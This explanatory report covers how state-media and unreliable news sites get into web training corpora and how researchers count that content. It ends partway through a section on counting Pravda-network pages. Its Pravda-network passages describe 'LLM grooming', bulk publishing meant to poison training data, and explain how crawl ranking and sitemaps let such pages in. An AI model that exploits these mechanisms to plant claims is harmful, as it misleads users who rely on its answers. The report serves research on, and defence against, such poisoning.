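# Disinformation-prone news sources in web training data: how they enter and whether they make language models less truthful

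## Unreliable news sources, web training data and truthfulness: the basic terms

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from text that developers collect from the web. Some of that text comes from state propaganda outlets, partisan sites and pages that invent news. Researchers want to know how much text from these sources ends up in training data, and whether it makes the models' answers less true.

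A claim from RT, the Russian state news network, could reach a chatbot's users through web training data. In November 2018, Russian border ships seized two Ukrainian gunboats and a tugboat near the Kerch Strait, between Crimea and Russia. Russian state media said the Ukrainian ships had crossed Russia's border illegally. If RT published a page saying this, an automatic program could copy it into a public archive. If the page survived engineers' filtering of the archive, a developer could train a model on it along with billions of others. Years later, a chatbot might tell someone who asks about the incident, as plain fact, that the Ukrainians broke the law. The early part of this path is well documented. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) analysed 105,579 distinct rt.com articles found in FineWeb, a large open training corpus. Counting pages cannot show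 whether any model repeats those articles.

### From web page to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. The corpus is the filtered collection of text that the model trains on. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) points out that it is far too big for people to label or review.

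Much of the raw material for web training data comes from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has maintained a free archive of web pages since 2008. By mid-2023 the archive held about 9.5 petabytes, and each monthly crawl captured three to five billion addresses. Common Crawl's staff deliberately leave in content such as hate speech because someone may want to study it, so AI developers work from filtered versions. Baack examined 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version. Google's C4 is an early example, and Hugging Face's FineWeb is a newer one with more than 15 trillion tokens of English text. OpenAI and Meta disclosed nothing about the data behind GPT-4 and Llama 2, so findings about open corpora can be applied to models like these only by inference.

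A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, workers write good answers to sample questions and rank several of the model's replies, and developers train the model to produce replies like those ranked highly. Post-training can change how the model talks about a subject without erasing what it learned in pretraining.

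Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the software searches the web for pages relevant to a question and gives them to the model. A chatbot can then repeat a false claim from an article published long after training ended. An audit of a chatbot with web search switched on therefore tests the effects of training data and retrieval together.

### Falsehood, propaganda and slant

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the motive of the person spreading it. Disinformation is the deliberate kind, where someone invents or manipulates a claim to deceive. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, so a disinformation-prone source here means a news site that repeatedly publishes false or manipulated claims, according to a stated rating or list. Propaganda promotes the aims of a government or movement, and can use true statements as well as false ones. Partisan slant is a choice of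 stories, facts and words that favours one side.

A news report can be slanted without containing a false sentence. Li and colleagues had language models extract stand-alone factual statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media. In a statement from the Russian side about the Kerch Strait incident, over 20 Ukrainian sailors were "restrained" when Russia "arrested" their vessels. In a Ukrainian one, 24 sailors were "captured" when Russian border ships "seized" the vessels. Both can be accurate, since 24 is over 20 and "arrest" is an ordinary legal term for detaining a ship, but the first makes the incident sound like police work and the second like an attack. Some of the wording may come from the extraction models, which rewrote sentences so that they would make sense alone. The Russian claim that the ships crossed the border "illegally" is different, because its truth depends on whose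 waters those are, which the two countries dispute.

### How raters classify sources

Billions of pages are too many to check one at a time, so researchers take a domain rating, which is a reliability score for a whole website, and apply it to every page on the site.

NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites, uses nine pass-or-fail tests worth 100 points. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, a site earns the most points, 22, for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level. It earns 18 for gathering news responsibly, 12.5 for correcting errors, 12.5 for separating news from opinion, and 10 for honest headlines. The remaining 25 points are for transparency about owners, editors, authors and advertising. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60, which its *Note to Users* explains was also the cutoff between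 its former red and green marks.

A site that fails only NewsGuard's falsehood test keeps 78 points and the label "Generally Credible". It would probably fail the news-gathering test too, because NewsGuard lists publishing falsehoods as a possible reason for failing it, and its score would then be exactly 60. A site that publishes nothing false could still lose every point for corrections, opinion and transparency and score 50. A study that sets its cut-off at 60 therefore selects for poor journalistic practice, which overlaps with publishing falsehoods but isn't the same thing.

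Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, scores political lean and accuracy separately. Its *Methodology* sets out a factual scale from 0 (best) to 10, weighted 40% on failed fact checks, 25% each on sourcing and transparency, and 10% on one-sidedness. A source scoring 6.5 or more is rated "low" for accuracy, and one scoring 8.5 or more "very low". Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and five full stories per source. They may read much more, but the minimum is a small sample for a site with a hundred thousand articles. The organisation describes its ratings as structured human assessments and says its approach to bias is tailored mainly to American politics.

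The Iffy.news index builds on those ratings. Its creator, Barrett Golding, told the Reynolds Journalism Institute (RJI) that it includes only sites with low or very low factual ratings and ignores bias. That may no longer be true of the data in circulation. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) merges 2,040 Iffy domains with 825 from an older list, OpenSources.co, to get 2,672 distinct domains. It classes 1,335 of these as "mixed", meaning they publish some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading content. Even if every OpenSources entry were mixed, at least 510 of the mixed domains must come from Iffy alone. Anyone using such a list to measure "fake news" in a corpus should check which categories it includes. A site's reliability can't be judged from its absence from the list, and most of the listed sites are in English.

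State media need a different kind of label. The term covers outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, from the BBC to RT. State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, classifies them by three criteria, set out in its *A Typology*: whether the state supplies at least half the budget, whether it owns the outlet or appoints most of the board on political grounds, and whether it controls coverage. These criteria produce seven levels, which *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) describes roughly as follows.

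| Level, from most to least controlled | Money and ownership | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| State controlled | The state funds and runs the outlet | The state sets or approves the line |
| Captured public | The state owns or manages it | Authorities shape content through management |
| Captured private | Private owners depend on government contracts or advertising | Owners' dependence compromises the agenda |
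| Independent, state funded and managed | The state funds and manages it | No direct interference, but fragile |
| Independent, state funded | State money, independent governance | Independent, with some financial risk |
| Independent, state managed | State ownership or governance, mostly other money | The state generally respects autonomy |
| Independent public | Safeguards insulate both from government | Independent |

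Studies often combine these into two groups. Li and colleagues count the top three rows as controlled state media and the other four as independent. The November 2026 edition of State Media Monitor's *Global Study* places 493 of its 588 entries (83.8%) in the controlled group. These labels don't measure accuracy. Al Jazeera and RT are both labelled "state controlled", and Li and colleagues say they don't judge the truthfulness of any outlet.

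### What a label on a whole site misses

Unreliable sites publish many true articles. Samples from the dataset that Li and colleagues built include an Azerbaijani state agency's item on natural honey and a Qatari newspaper's report on an FA Cup draw. A model can learn accurate information from such pages. Reliable sites also publish false articles, and a site can pass NewsGuard's falsehood test if it generally corrects major mistakes quickly. But a crawler may copy a page before it is corrected, leaving the error in the archive. Microsoft notes in its help page for the NewsGuard tool that the Seattle Times has a perfect score and still prints opinion pieces, because the score applies to the site and not to each article.

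Fact checks of individual claims currently cover too few domains to fill the gap. When Loth and colleagues searched Google's fact-check database for their 2,672 domains, only 67 had any entries.

Domain labels also don't carry over when text is republished on another website. Dragomir and Jasin report that outlets in six Southeast Asian countries have deepened partnerships with Xinhua, China's state news agency, and other Chinese state media, including joint news content. An article from such a partnership gets the label of the website that hosts it.

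A source's classification can also change over time. The U.S. Agency for Global Media is the federal agency that runs Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, and it funds separate networks such as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. From 2022 to 2024, State Media Monitor classed it as independent, state funded and managed. In 2025, after the Trump administration took direct control of the agency, State Media Monitor changed the label to "state controlled". Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year of their data, back to 2013, so a Voice of America story from 2015 counts as controlled state media. American outlets account for 15.7 million pages in the English part of their dataset, and 58.3% of those, about 9 million, count as controlled, whereas none would have under the 2024 labels.

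Li and colleagues also apply the controlled label more widely than the raters intended. In *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), State Media Monitor restricts the classification to the federal broadcasters and says the networks the agency funds need individual assessments, but Li and colleagues list Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia under the same label. Back-dating labels can also make a controlled outlet look independent. Dragomir and Jasin upgraded the Polish broadcaster TVP to independent in 2025 after years of political capture, and applying that label retroactively misclassifies its output from those years. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and plan to apply historical labels in later work.

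### Truthfulness and valence

Truthfulness is how far a model's statements are true, and valence is how favourable they are to a government, party or person. Russian outlets tend to describe the Kerch Strait Bridge by its technical specifications and construction milestones, while Ukrainian ones mention that it leads to annexed territory. A model that learned only the Russian description could give an answer that favours Moscow but contains no error. Rating scales for news sources mix truthfulness and valence slightly. For example, one-sidedness makes up a tenth of Media Bias/Fact Check's factual score.

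An experiment on retrieval by Li and colleagues shows why the two need separate scores. They put 720 questions about 251 disputed territories to four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, in the languages of the claimant countries and in English. For factuality they checked whether the English answer named the same country as Wikipedia. For geopolitical bias they compared agreement with Wikipedia across languages:

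bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − average agreement in the other claimants' languages) ÷ average agreement in the other claimants' languages

If the answers agree 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 50% in the others, the bias is 60%. Bias was lower when the models were given articles from all the claimants' state media together than when they were given only articles from the country whose language the question was in. But factuality was lowest with the pooled articles, so measuring only bias would have made pooling look like an improvement. Wikipedia is a debatable standard of truth for contested land, and newer models may behave differently, but these results show that bias can improve while factuality worsens.

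### The four links

For a source to cause a false answer through training, four things have to happen:

1. A crawler copies the page that carries the false claim.
2. The filters keep that page in the corpus.
3. The model learns the claim in pretraining.
4. The model still states the claim after post-training, in reply to a question that someone asks.

The chance that a false claim gets through the whole chain is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each of the four steps happened half the time, one false claim in sixteen would get through. The real values are unknown and surely differ from claim to claim, but the multiplication explains why a large number of pages can have a small effect, and why one unlikely step is enough to make a claim unlikely to reach the answer.

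Each link also needs its own kind of evidence. Finding a page in a finished corpus establishes the first two links for that corpus. The third is harder to establish because "learned" can mean that a model can continue an RT article nearly word for word, that it has absorbed the claim as fact, or that it has learned only that Russian media make the claim, which is true and useful knowledge. Testing the fourth link requires questioning the finished assistant, and even a false answer does not identify its source, since another website may have carried the same claim or the model may have generated it without a source. Retrieval skips the first three links because the model can read the false page for the first time while it is answering.

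## How news sites get into web crawls

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, copies only a small part of the web. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). An average crawl links to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by one of the organisation's engineers (Nagel, 2023). Which news sites are included, and how much of each, depends on how Common Crawl chooses among those addresses and on which sites allow CCBot access.

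### Ranking sites by their links

Baack reports that Common Crawl's database of addresses that CCBot might visit held about 25 billion entries in August 2023. Nagel lists three sources of additions. About 4 billion addresses came from links on pages in the previous crawl, and about 1.5 billion came from a quick one-day crawl that started at the homepages of 40 million sites. About 4 billion more came from sitemaps, files in which site owners list their pages for crawlers. A publisher can therefore offer pages to CCBot without waiting for anyone to link to them.

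An address in the database still has to compete for a place in the crawl. Common Crawl's software scores each domain by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily one can reach the domain by following links from the rest of the web. The formula appears in Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*:

H(v) = sum of 1 ÷ d(v, u) over every other domain u

Here d(v, u) is the number of links in the shortest chain between domain u and domain v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain three links away adds 1/3. Suppose 100 domains link to a news site, and 5,000 others link to those 100 but not to the site. Together they add 100 + 2,500 = 2,600 to the site's score.

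Common Crawl prefers this measure to Google's PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important sites, because harmonic centrality is harder for spammers to manipulate. If someone builds 1,000 sites that link only to each other, each site gets 999 points. One link from a site that a million other domains link to directly is worth about 500,000 points. A propaganda network therefore gains far more from one prominent site's link than from linking its own sites together. The reason for a link doesn't affect the score, so a newspaper that links to a hoax to debunk it may raise the hoaxer's score. Authors can add a "nofollow" tag to such a link, which Common Crawl honours.

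A domain's rank determines its budget, the number of its addresses that can go into one crawl. In 2022, according to Nagel, the budget was up to 35 million addresses for each of the top domains and 1,000 for each domain that ranked below about 64 millionth or that CCBot had never seen. The software also favours pages that CCBot has never visited or has not visited for some time, although Baack found that about half of each crawl still consists of addresses from earlier crawls.

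Nobody checks what the pages claim at any point in this process. Common Crawl's staff intervene manually only against spam, such as clusters of junk sites that can trap the crawler. In October 2017, 56 million pages from one such cluster entered the archive, making up 1.5% of that crawl.

### What CCBot asks for and what it stores

Before CCBot fetches pages from a site, it checks for a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists the parts of the site that each crawler may visit. An owner can close a whole site to CCBot with two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing everything. The file is only a request, and some crawlers ignore it, but Common Crawl promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that CCBot will obey it. Owners can also put the address of their sitemap in the file, and CCBot will use it. If a site has no robots.txt file, the standard allows crawlers to visit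 any part of the site.

CCBot then downloads the page's HTML, the code that the site's server sends. Common Crawl stores this code and a plain-text version of it. CCBot does not run JavaScript programs, so it misses any text that they would load in a reader's browser after the page arrives.

Common Crawl also runs a separate crawl of news sites, which it updates more often than its monthly crawl. Only one of the 47 models that Baack examined used the news crawl, so the monthly crawl matters far more for training data.

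### Reliable publishers opt out more often

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of reliable and unreliable news sites. The reliable group was 3,369 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high or very high for factual reporting. The unreliable group was 710 sites that it rates low or very low and classes as questionable, conspiracy or pseudoscience sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable ones banned at least one AI crawler entirely, against 9.1% of the unreliable ones. Unreliable sites are also less likely to have the file. When working sites without one are included, the shares are about 58% and 7%.

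Most of the gap for CCBot opened within a few months. OpenAI had announced its own crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and publishers had reacted with hostility. The table shows the share of sites that banned CCBot from every page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took these figures from old copies of robots.txt files in the Internet Archive.

| Date | Reliable sites | Unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|
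| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 43.0% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.2% | 3.1% |

Of 100 sites of each kind, these rules would leave about 52 reliable sites and 97 unreliable ones open to CCBot. The pattern is much the same for GPTBot. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reliable sites and 4.7% of the unreliable ones banned it.

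Part of the gap may come from size, since popular sites have more staff to manage crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reliable and unreliable sites behaved similarly among roughly the 10,000 most visited websites, but differed clearly among less visited ones. Even so, 10 of the 14 unreliable sites they could check in the top 10,000 placed no limits on AI crawlers.

Site owners can also set their servers to refuse a crawler, regardless of robots.txt. When the researchers sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 24.8% of reliable sites and 25.6% of unreliable ones refused ClaudeBot, while 18.0% of reliable sites and 10.2% of unreliable ones refused Anthropic-AI. Unreliable sites are therefore less open to AI crawlers than their robots.txt files suggest. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot, so it doesn't show how much the gap between reliable and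 unreliable sites narrows for Common Crawl.

Opt-outs are still common in 2026, especially among the largest publishers. In January, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites block at least one AI training crawler. A study of top news sites by the marketing firm BuzzStream, covered by Search Engine Journal, found that 75% block CCBot, the most-blocked training crawler. In a broader sample of about 500 publishers, 41.3% block CCBot and just over half block no AI crawler, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

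Some publishers now go further than robots.txt. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) describes a letter in which a trade association asked Common Crawl to respect the opt-outs of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reported in June that one entry in Common Crawl's public register of opt-outs covers more than 900 news websites.

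An opt-out does little about pages that Common Crawl has already copied. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director explains that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication (Skrenta, 2025). Instead, it hides the publisher's old pages from its search tools and leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls. Developers usually combine crawls from several years, so a corpus can contain a newspaper's reporting up to the date it opted out and little afterwards, while an unreliable site's pages continue to the present. The imbalance should therefore be greatest for recent events. Li and colleagues attribute a sharp fall in FineWeb's independent state media content in 2024 to publishers opting out.

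### Paywalls keep out less than one might expect

Many paywalls do not stop CCBot. This reduces any advantage that state media might have in web crawls because they are usually free to read, while many reliable newspapers charge. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation that Alex Reisner published in The Atlantic in November 2025. On many news sites, the server sends the whole article to every visitor, and a JavaScript program then hides the text from those without a subscription. CCBot never runs the program, so it stores the complete article. Reisner found millions of articles in the archive from publishers that normally charge readers, including The Economist, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times.

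Skrenta denied that CCBot goes behind paywalls and wrote that it does not log in to websites or use any method to evade restrictions. Both accounts can be accurate, because CCBot doesn't need to log in if the server sends the full text to every visitor. If the server withholds the article until a subscriber logs in, CCBot gets only the preview. How much paywalls skew the archive towards free sites therefore depends on how publishers build the paywalls.

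### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, unconnected with the Soviet newspaper. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. Viginum found that the sites produce no original reporting and mostly relay material from Russian news agencies, official websites and pro-Russian social media accounts. The American Sunlight Project, NewsGuard and the research company CheckFirst have since investigated the network. *Pravda in the pipeline*, which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026, reports that the network has spread millions of pieces of propaganda with the help of AI tools.

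DFRLab's researchers consider the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. The American Sunlight Project calls this practice LLM grooming, which means publishing text in bulk in the hope that models will learn or retrieve it. DFRLab infers the intent from how the network behaves and presents no statement or internal document from its operators. The volume of text is consistent with that intent, since few people could want to read so much of it, but it could also be meant to fill search results. The network's sitemap is even weaker evidence, because sitemaps are an ordinary part of the web and Common Crawl samples addresses from 20 million of them.

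In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab attributes the rise partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which make its pages easy for crawlers to find, and partly to a probable rise in the domain's ranking with CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The crawl budgets Nagel describes support the second explanation. If the 2022 limits still applied, a domain in the lowest tier could have supplied at most about 12,000 addresses in a year of monthly crawls, so the site must have ranked above that tier. The sitemap grew much faster than the number of archived pages, so CCBot collected only some of the pages listed.

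Even if all forty thousand pages had been in a single crawl the size of August 2026's, they would make up about 0.002% of it. Li and colleagues found more than twice as many distinct RT articles in FineWeb, after filtering. DFRLab calls the Pravda figure "paltry" next to the whole archive, but predicts that the pages will skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. The model it tested had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its material.

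### Pages that CCBot cannot read

Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Google's Threat Intelligence Group described it in 2024. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visited many of the network's websites, but DFRLab's researchers checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in any of them. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which CCBot does not run.

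The page template kept the text of these articles out of the archive, probably by accident. The operators could fix this by having their servers send the text with the page. The exclusion did not depend on the articles' content, so a reliable newspaper that built its site the same way would also be left out.

Glassbridge sites also carry press releases from paying customers. The releases do not depend on JavaScript, and CCBot captured them. One came from CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, and promoted a documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War. CGTN timed it to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. DFRLab researchers later got a Meta model to complete the release almost word for word.

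### Copies on other sites

Press releases are one of several ways text reaches the archive through a website other than its publisher's. Newspapers reprint stories from news agencies under syndication deals, such as the partnerships with Xinhua that Dragomir and Jasin found in Southeast Asia. Aggregators copy articles automatically, as the Pravda sites do with Russian state media. CCBot applies the host site's rank, budget and robots.txt rules to each copy. A well-linked newspaper that reprints a story from a low-ranked propaganda outlet can therefore improve the story's chance of being archived.

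Copying also makes blocking a domain less effective, because a developer who removes every rt.com page from a corpus still keeps any RT articles that other sites have reprinted. DFRLab found at least 17 captures from 2023 of one RT article, published that January, which promoted the false story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl publishes at most one main crawl a month, so CCBot probably found the article at more than one address. The extra addresses could be variants on RT's own site or copies on other sites, and blocking rt.com would leave only the copies.

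Reliable reporting also spreads through republication, which offsets some of the loss from opt-outs. The Associated Press and Reuters are on Common Crawl's opt-out register, but many newspapers carry their stories. CCBot can still copy an Associated Press report from the website of a newspaper that has not blocked it.

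## How much training text comes from these sources

Researchers measure unreliable text in a corpus either by checking each document's web address against a list of sites or by comparing its wording with articles whose origin they know. The results can differ widely. Li and colleagues matched addresses and traced 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, to state media. Waight and colleagues matched wording for a 2026 study in Nature and found text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another multilingual corpus. The corpora and definitions differ, but much of the eightfold gap probably comes from copies on websites that aren't on any list of state media.

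### Matching by web address

The researcher shortens each document's web address to the name of the site and looks it up. This is fast enough to run on billions of documents, but it needs a corpus that keeps the addresses, and some, such as The Pile, do not.

The method overcounts because it includes every page on a listed site. For example, Li and colleagues count as controlled state media a South African report on a new album by the Afrobeats singer Davido.

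Counts based on lists of sites are too low because most sites are on no list. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) matched about 11,500 rated domains to a map of Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl. The map still had 45 million domains after those with few links were removed, so at most one domain in about 3,900 had a rating. Rated sites tend to be large, so their share of pages is higher. Lists also differ in which sites they include. The two that Loth and colleagues merged share only 193 domains, so a researcher with the shorter list would miss 1,847 of the 2,040 on the longer one.

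Blogs are especially hard to rate by domain. A single rating for blogspot.com would be meaningless, since the site hosts vast numbers of unrelated authors. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the blog hosts BlogSpot and WordPress supplied more of the left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma, a corpus used to train the open model OLMo 2, than any newspaper did.

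Copies on other sites are also missing from the counts. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found verbatim copies of RT articles on state-controlled or state-captured outlets in seven countries, including Cambodia, Nigeria and Iran, as well as original or reposted RT articles on Substack and Telegram. A search for all state media might find the Cambodian copy, but it would be counted as Cambodian.

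### Matching by wording

Text matching can find copies wherever they are. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive output from language models, used it to find out which documents two corpora had in common. The researchers cut each document into overlapping strings of five characters and compared the sets of strings:

similarity = strings found in both documents ÷ strings found in either document

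They treated two documents as the same if their similarity was at least 0.9. Each corpus had about eight million documents, so checking every pair would have taken 64 trillion comparisons. They therefore gave each document a short fingerprint, designed so that similar documents usually get matching ones, and compared only documents whose fingerprints matched.

Suppose an RT article contains 1,900 different strings. If another site copies it and the page adds 100 new strings from the site's menu, the copy scores 1,900 ÷ 2,000 = 0.95 and counts as a match. If the site instead adds an introduction with 500 new strings, the score is 1,900 ÷ 2,400 = 0.79, and the method misses the copy. It also misses translations, paraphrases and any article the researcher didn't already have.

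A researcher can catch more copies by lowering the similarity threshold or searching for shared phrases, but this also brings in documents that aren't copies. For example, a newspaper that quotes a minister's speech shares phrases with the state news agency that published the speech, and a fact check shares phrases with the hoax it quotes. A model trained on the whole fact check is also trained on the statement that the claim is false.

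A site's share of a training corpus depends on whether researchers count documents or tokens. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports both for each domain. A site that posts thousands of three-sentence items has a much larger share of the documents than of the tokens. Models train on tokens, but a researcher who wants to know how many times a claim appears needs the document count.

### Early counts: OpenWebText and C4

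*RealToxicityPrompts* also contains one of the earliest counts of unreliable news in training data. It examined the corpus used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI built this corpus from pages that Reddit users linked to, but the documents had no web addresses attached. The researchers therefore used OpenWebText, a public imitation that includes the addresses, and looked up its news sites in a set of reliability ratings. By matching text, they then found that at least 2.3 million OpenWebText documents, about 29%, were also in OpenAI's corpus.

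At least 272,000 of those shared documents came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. *RealToxicityPrompts* describes this as 12% of the documents with reliability ratings, but 272,000 is 12% of all 2.3 million shared documents, including pages from unrated sites. If 2.3 million is the correct base, the share among rated news pages must be higher. But the figure doesn't separate sites of mixed reliability from those of low reliability. The researchers call their estimates lower bounds because the ratings cover only some sites and OpenAI's corpus lacks web addresses.

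Twelve percent is far more than anyone has found in a general web crawl. Much of the difference arises because OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had linked to, and they link to a lot of news. Nearly all of the most common sites in OpenWebText are news sites. A general crawl also contains shops, manuals, forums and recipes, so news makes up a smaller share of it.

C4 is closer to a general crawl. Google made it from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in it. The Washington Post (2023) and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI analysed its 15 million websites. The Post could categorise roughly 10 million of them, which it ranked by number of tokens. Three sites with low NewsGuard scores ranked high: RT was 65th, the far-right American site Breitbart 159th, and VDARE,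 an anti-immigration site associated with white supremacy, 993rd.

A site can rank high in C4 and still supply a tiny share of its text. The New York Times ranked fourth, and Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* gives its share as 0.06% of all tokens, or roughly 94 million. RT ranked 61 places lower, so it must have supplied less. A site's share of a model's training data also differs from its share of C4, because developers mix several corpora. C4 made up 15% of the data for Meta's first LLaMA model. Another 67% came from other filtered Common Crawl text, and the Post did not count how much of that came from RT.

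The amount of text counted also depends on which list of sources is used. Al Jazeera was among C4's ten largest news sites, ranking well above RT. State Media Monitor labels both "state controlled", so a count of state-controlled media in C4 would include more text from Al Jazeera than from RT. The Post was looking for sites with low trust scores and did not name Al Jazeera as one.

### The WorldStateMedia audit

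Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, the broadest count by web address. They started with 640 outlets from State Media Monitor, had a language model suggest websites for each outlet and checked the suggestions by hand, which left 1,183 addresses. They pulled every matching page from FineWeb, which covers English crawls from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

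Many of these are copies of the same article from different crawls. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on data with both kinds removed did worse. When Li and colleagues kept one copy per URL, the total fell to 58 million and the English portion from 79 million to 21 million. A model trained once on all of English FineWeb would therefore process each state media article almost four times on average.

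The United States has the most English pages, and Russia is second with 8.26 million. Under the 2025 labels, which treat Voice of America as controlled, the United States also has more controlled English pages than Russia. Singapore, South Africa and Qatar together have 11.9 million English pages, all classed as controlled, compared with 10.6 million for Russia and China. "Controlled state media" in this dataset is therefore a much wider category than Russian and Chinese propaganda.

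Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Relabelling explains little of the rise, since the share still goes from 33% to 82% with State Media Monitor's 2022 labels. But state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Multiplying the two percentages for 2013 (0.36% × 0.386) shows that controlled outlets made up about 0.14% of all English pages in the crawl that year.

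| English crawl | State media, share of all pages | Controlled, share of state media | Controlled, share of all pages | Independent, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 38.6% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64.3% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93.1% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Over the whole period, controlled outlets rose slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18% of English pages, while independent ones lost about 95% of their share. The jump from 39% to 93% therefore comes mostly from the BBC and its peers disappearing from the crawl. The controlled outlets' share of the crawl has halved since early 2017.

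The controlled share of state media jumped twice. Between two crawls four weeks apart in autumn 2016, it rose from 36% to 60% because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. Governments can't have doubled their output in a month, so Common Crawl had probably started to fetch different pages. The second jump, from 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the first crawl of 2024, is consistent with the wave of publisher opt-outs. The share kept climbing as independent pages disappeared.

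Li and colleagues point out that controlled state media's share of news pages would be more informative than their share of all pages, but they did not calculate it. If news made up 5% of English pages, for example, controlled state media would be about 3.5% of news pages. Li and colleagues also undercount state media in countries where they are mainly radio and television, such as India, and outlets that have changed their web address since the early crawls.

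In some other languages the shares are far higher. The last column of this table again multiplies the two percentages before it.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | State media, share of pages | Controlled, share of state media | Controlled, share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
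| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Hungarian | 49.9 million | 3.1% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |

The Uyghur figure comes from only about 30,000 pages. Russian has about seven million state media pages, but they make up only 1% of the Russian total because so much other Russian text is online. A large share can also be harmless or even helpful, as in Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, where all the state media pages come from independent outlets.

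The 17.8% figure for Uyghur doesn't separate state media by country, so it isn't the share of Chinese propaganda. It could include both pages that accuse China of abuses in Xinjiang and pages that deny them, because the controlled group includes Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster whose Uyghur service reported critically on Beijing. None of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets labelled independent, but about two-fifths come from outlets with no label.

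### A count of Pravda pages that probably went wrong

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, an AI developer who has worked on a multilingual language model, tried to measure how much of the Pravda network's output had entered training data. He first searched Common Crawl for addresses containing "pravda", then compiled a list of 306 domains from work by DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future. In 29.1 billion documents, he found 3,783 matches for 2013, 879,992 for 2020 and 1,966,501 for 2024. He concluded that the network had been seeding the web since at least 2013.

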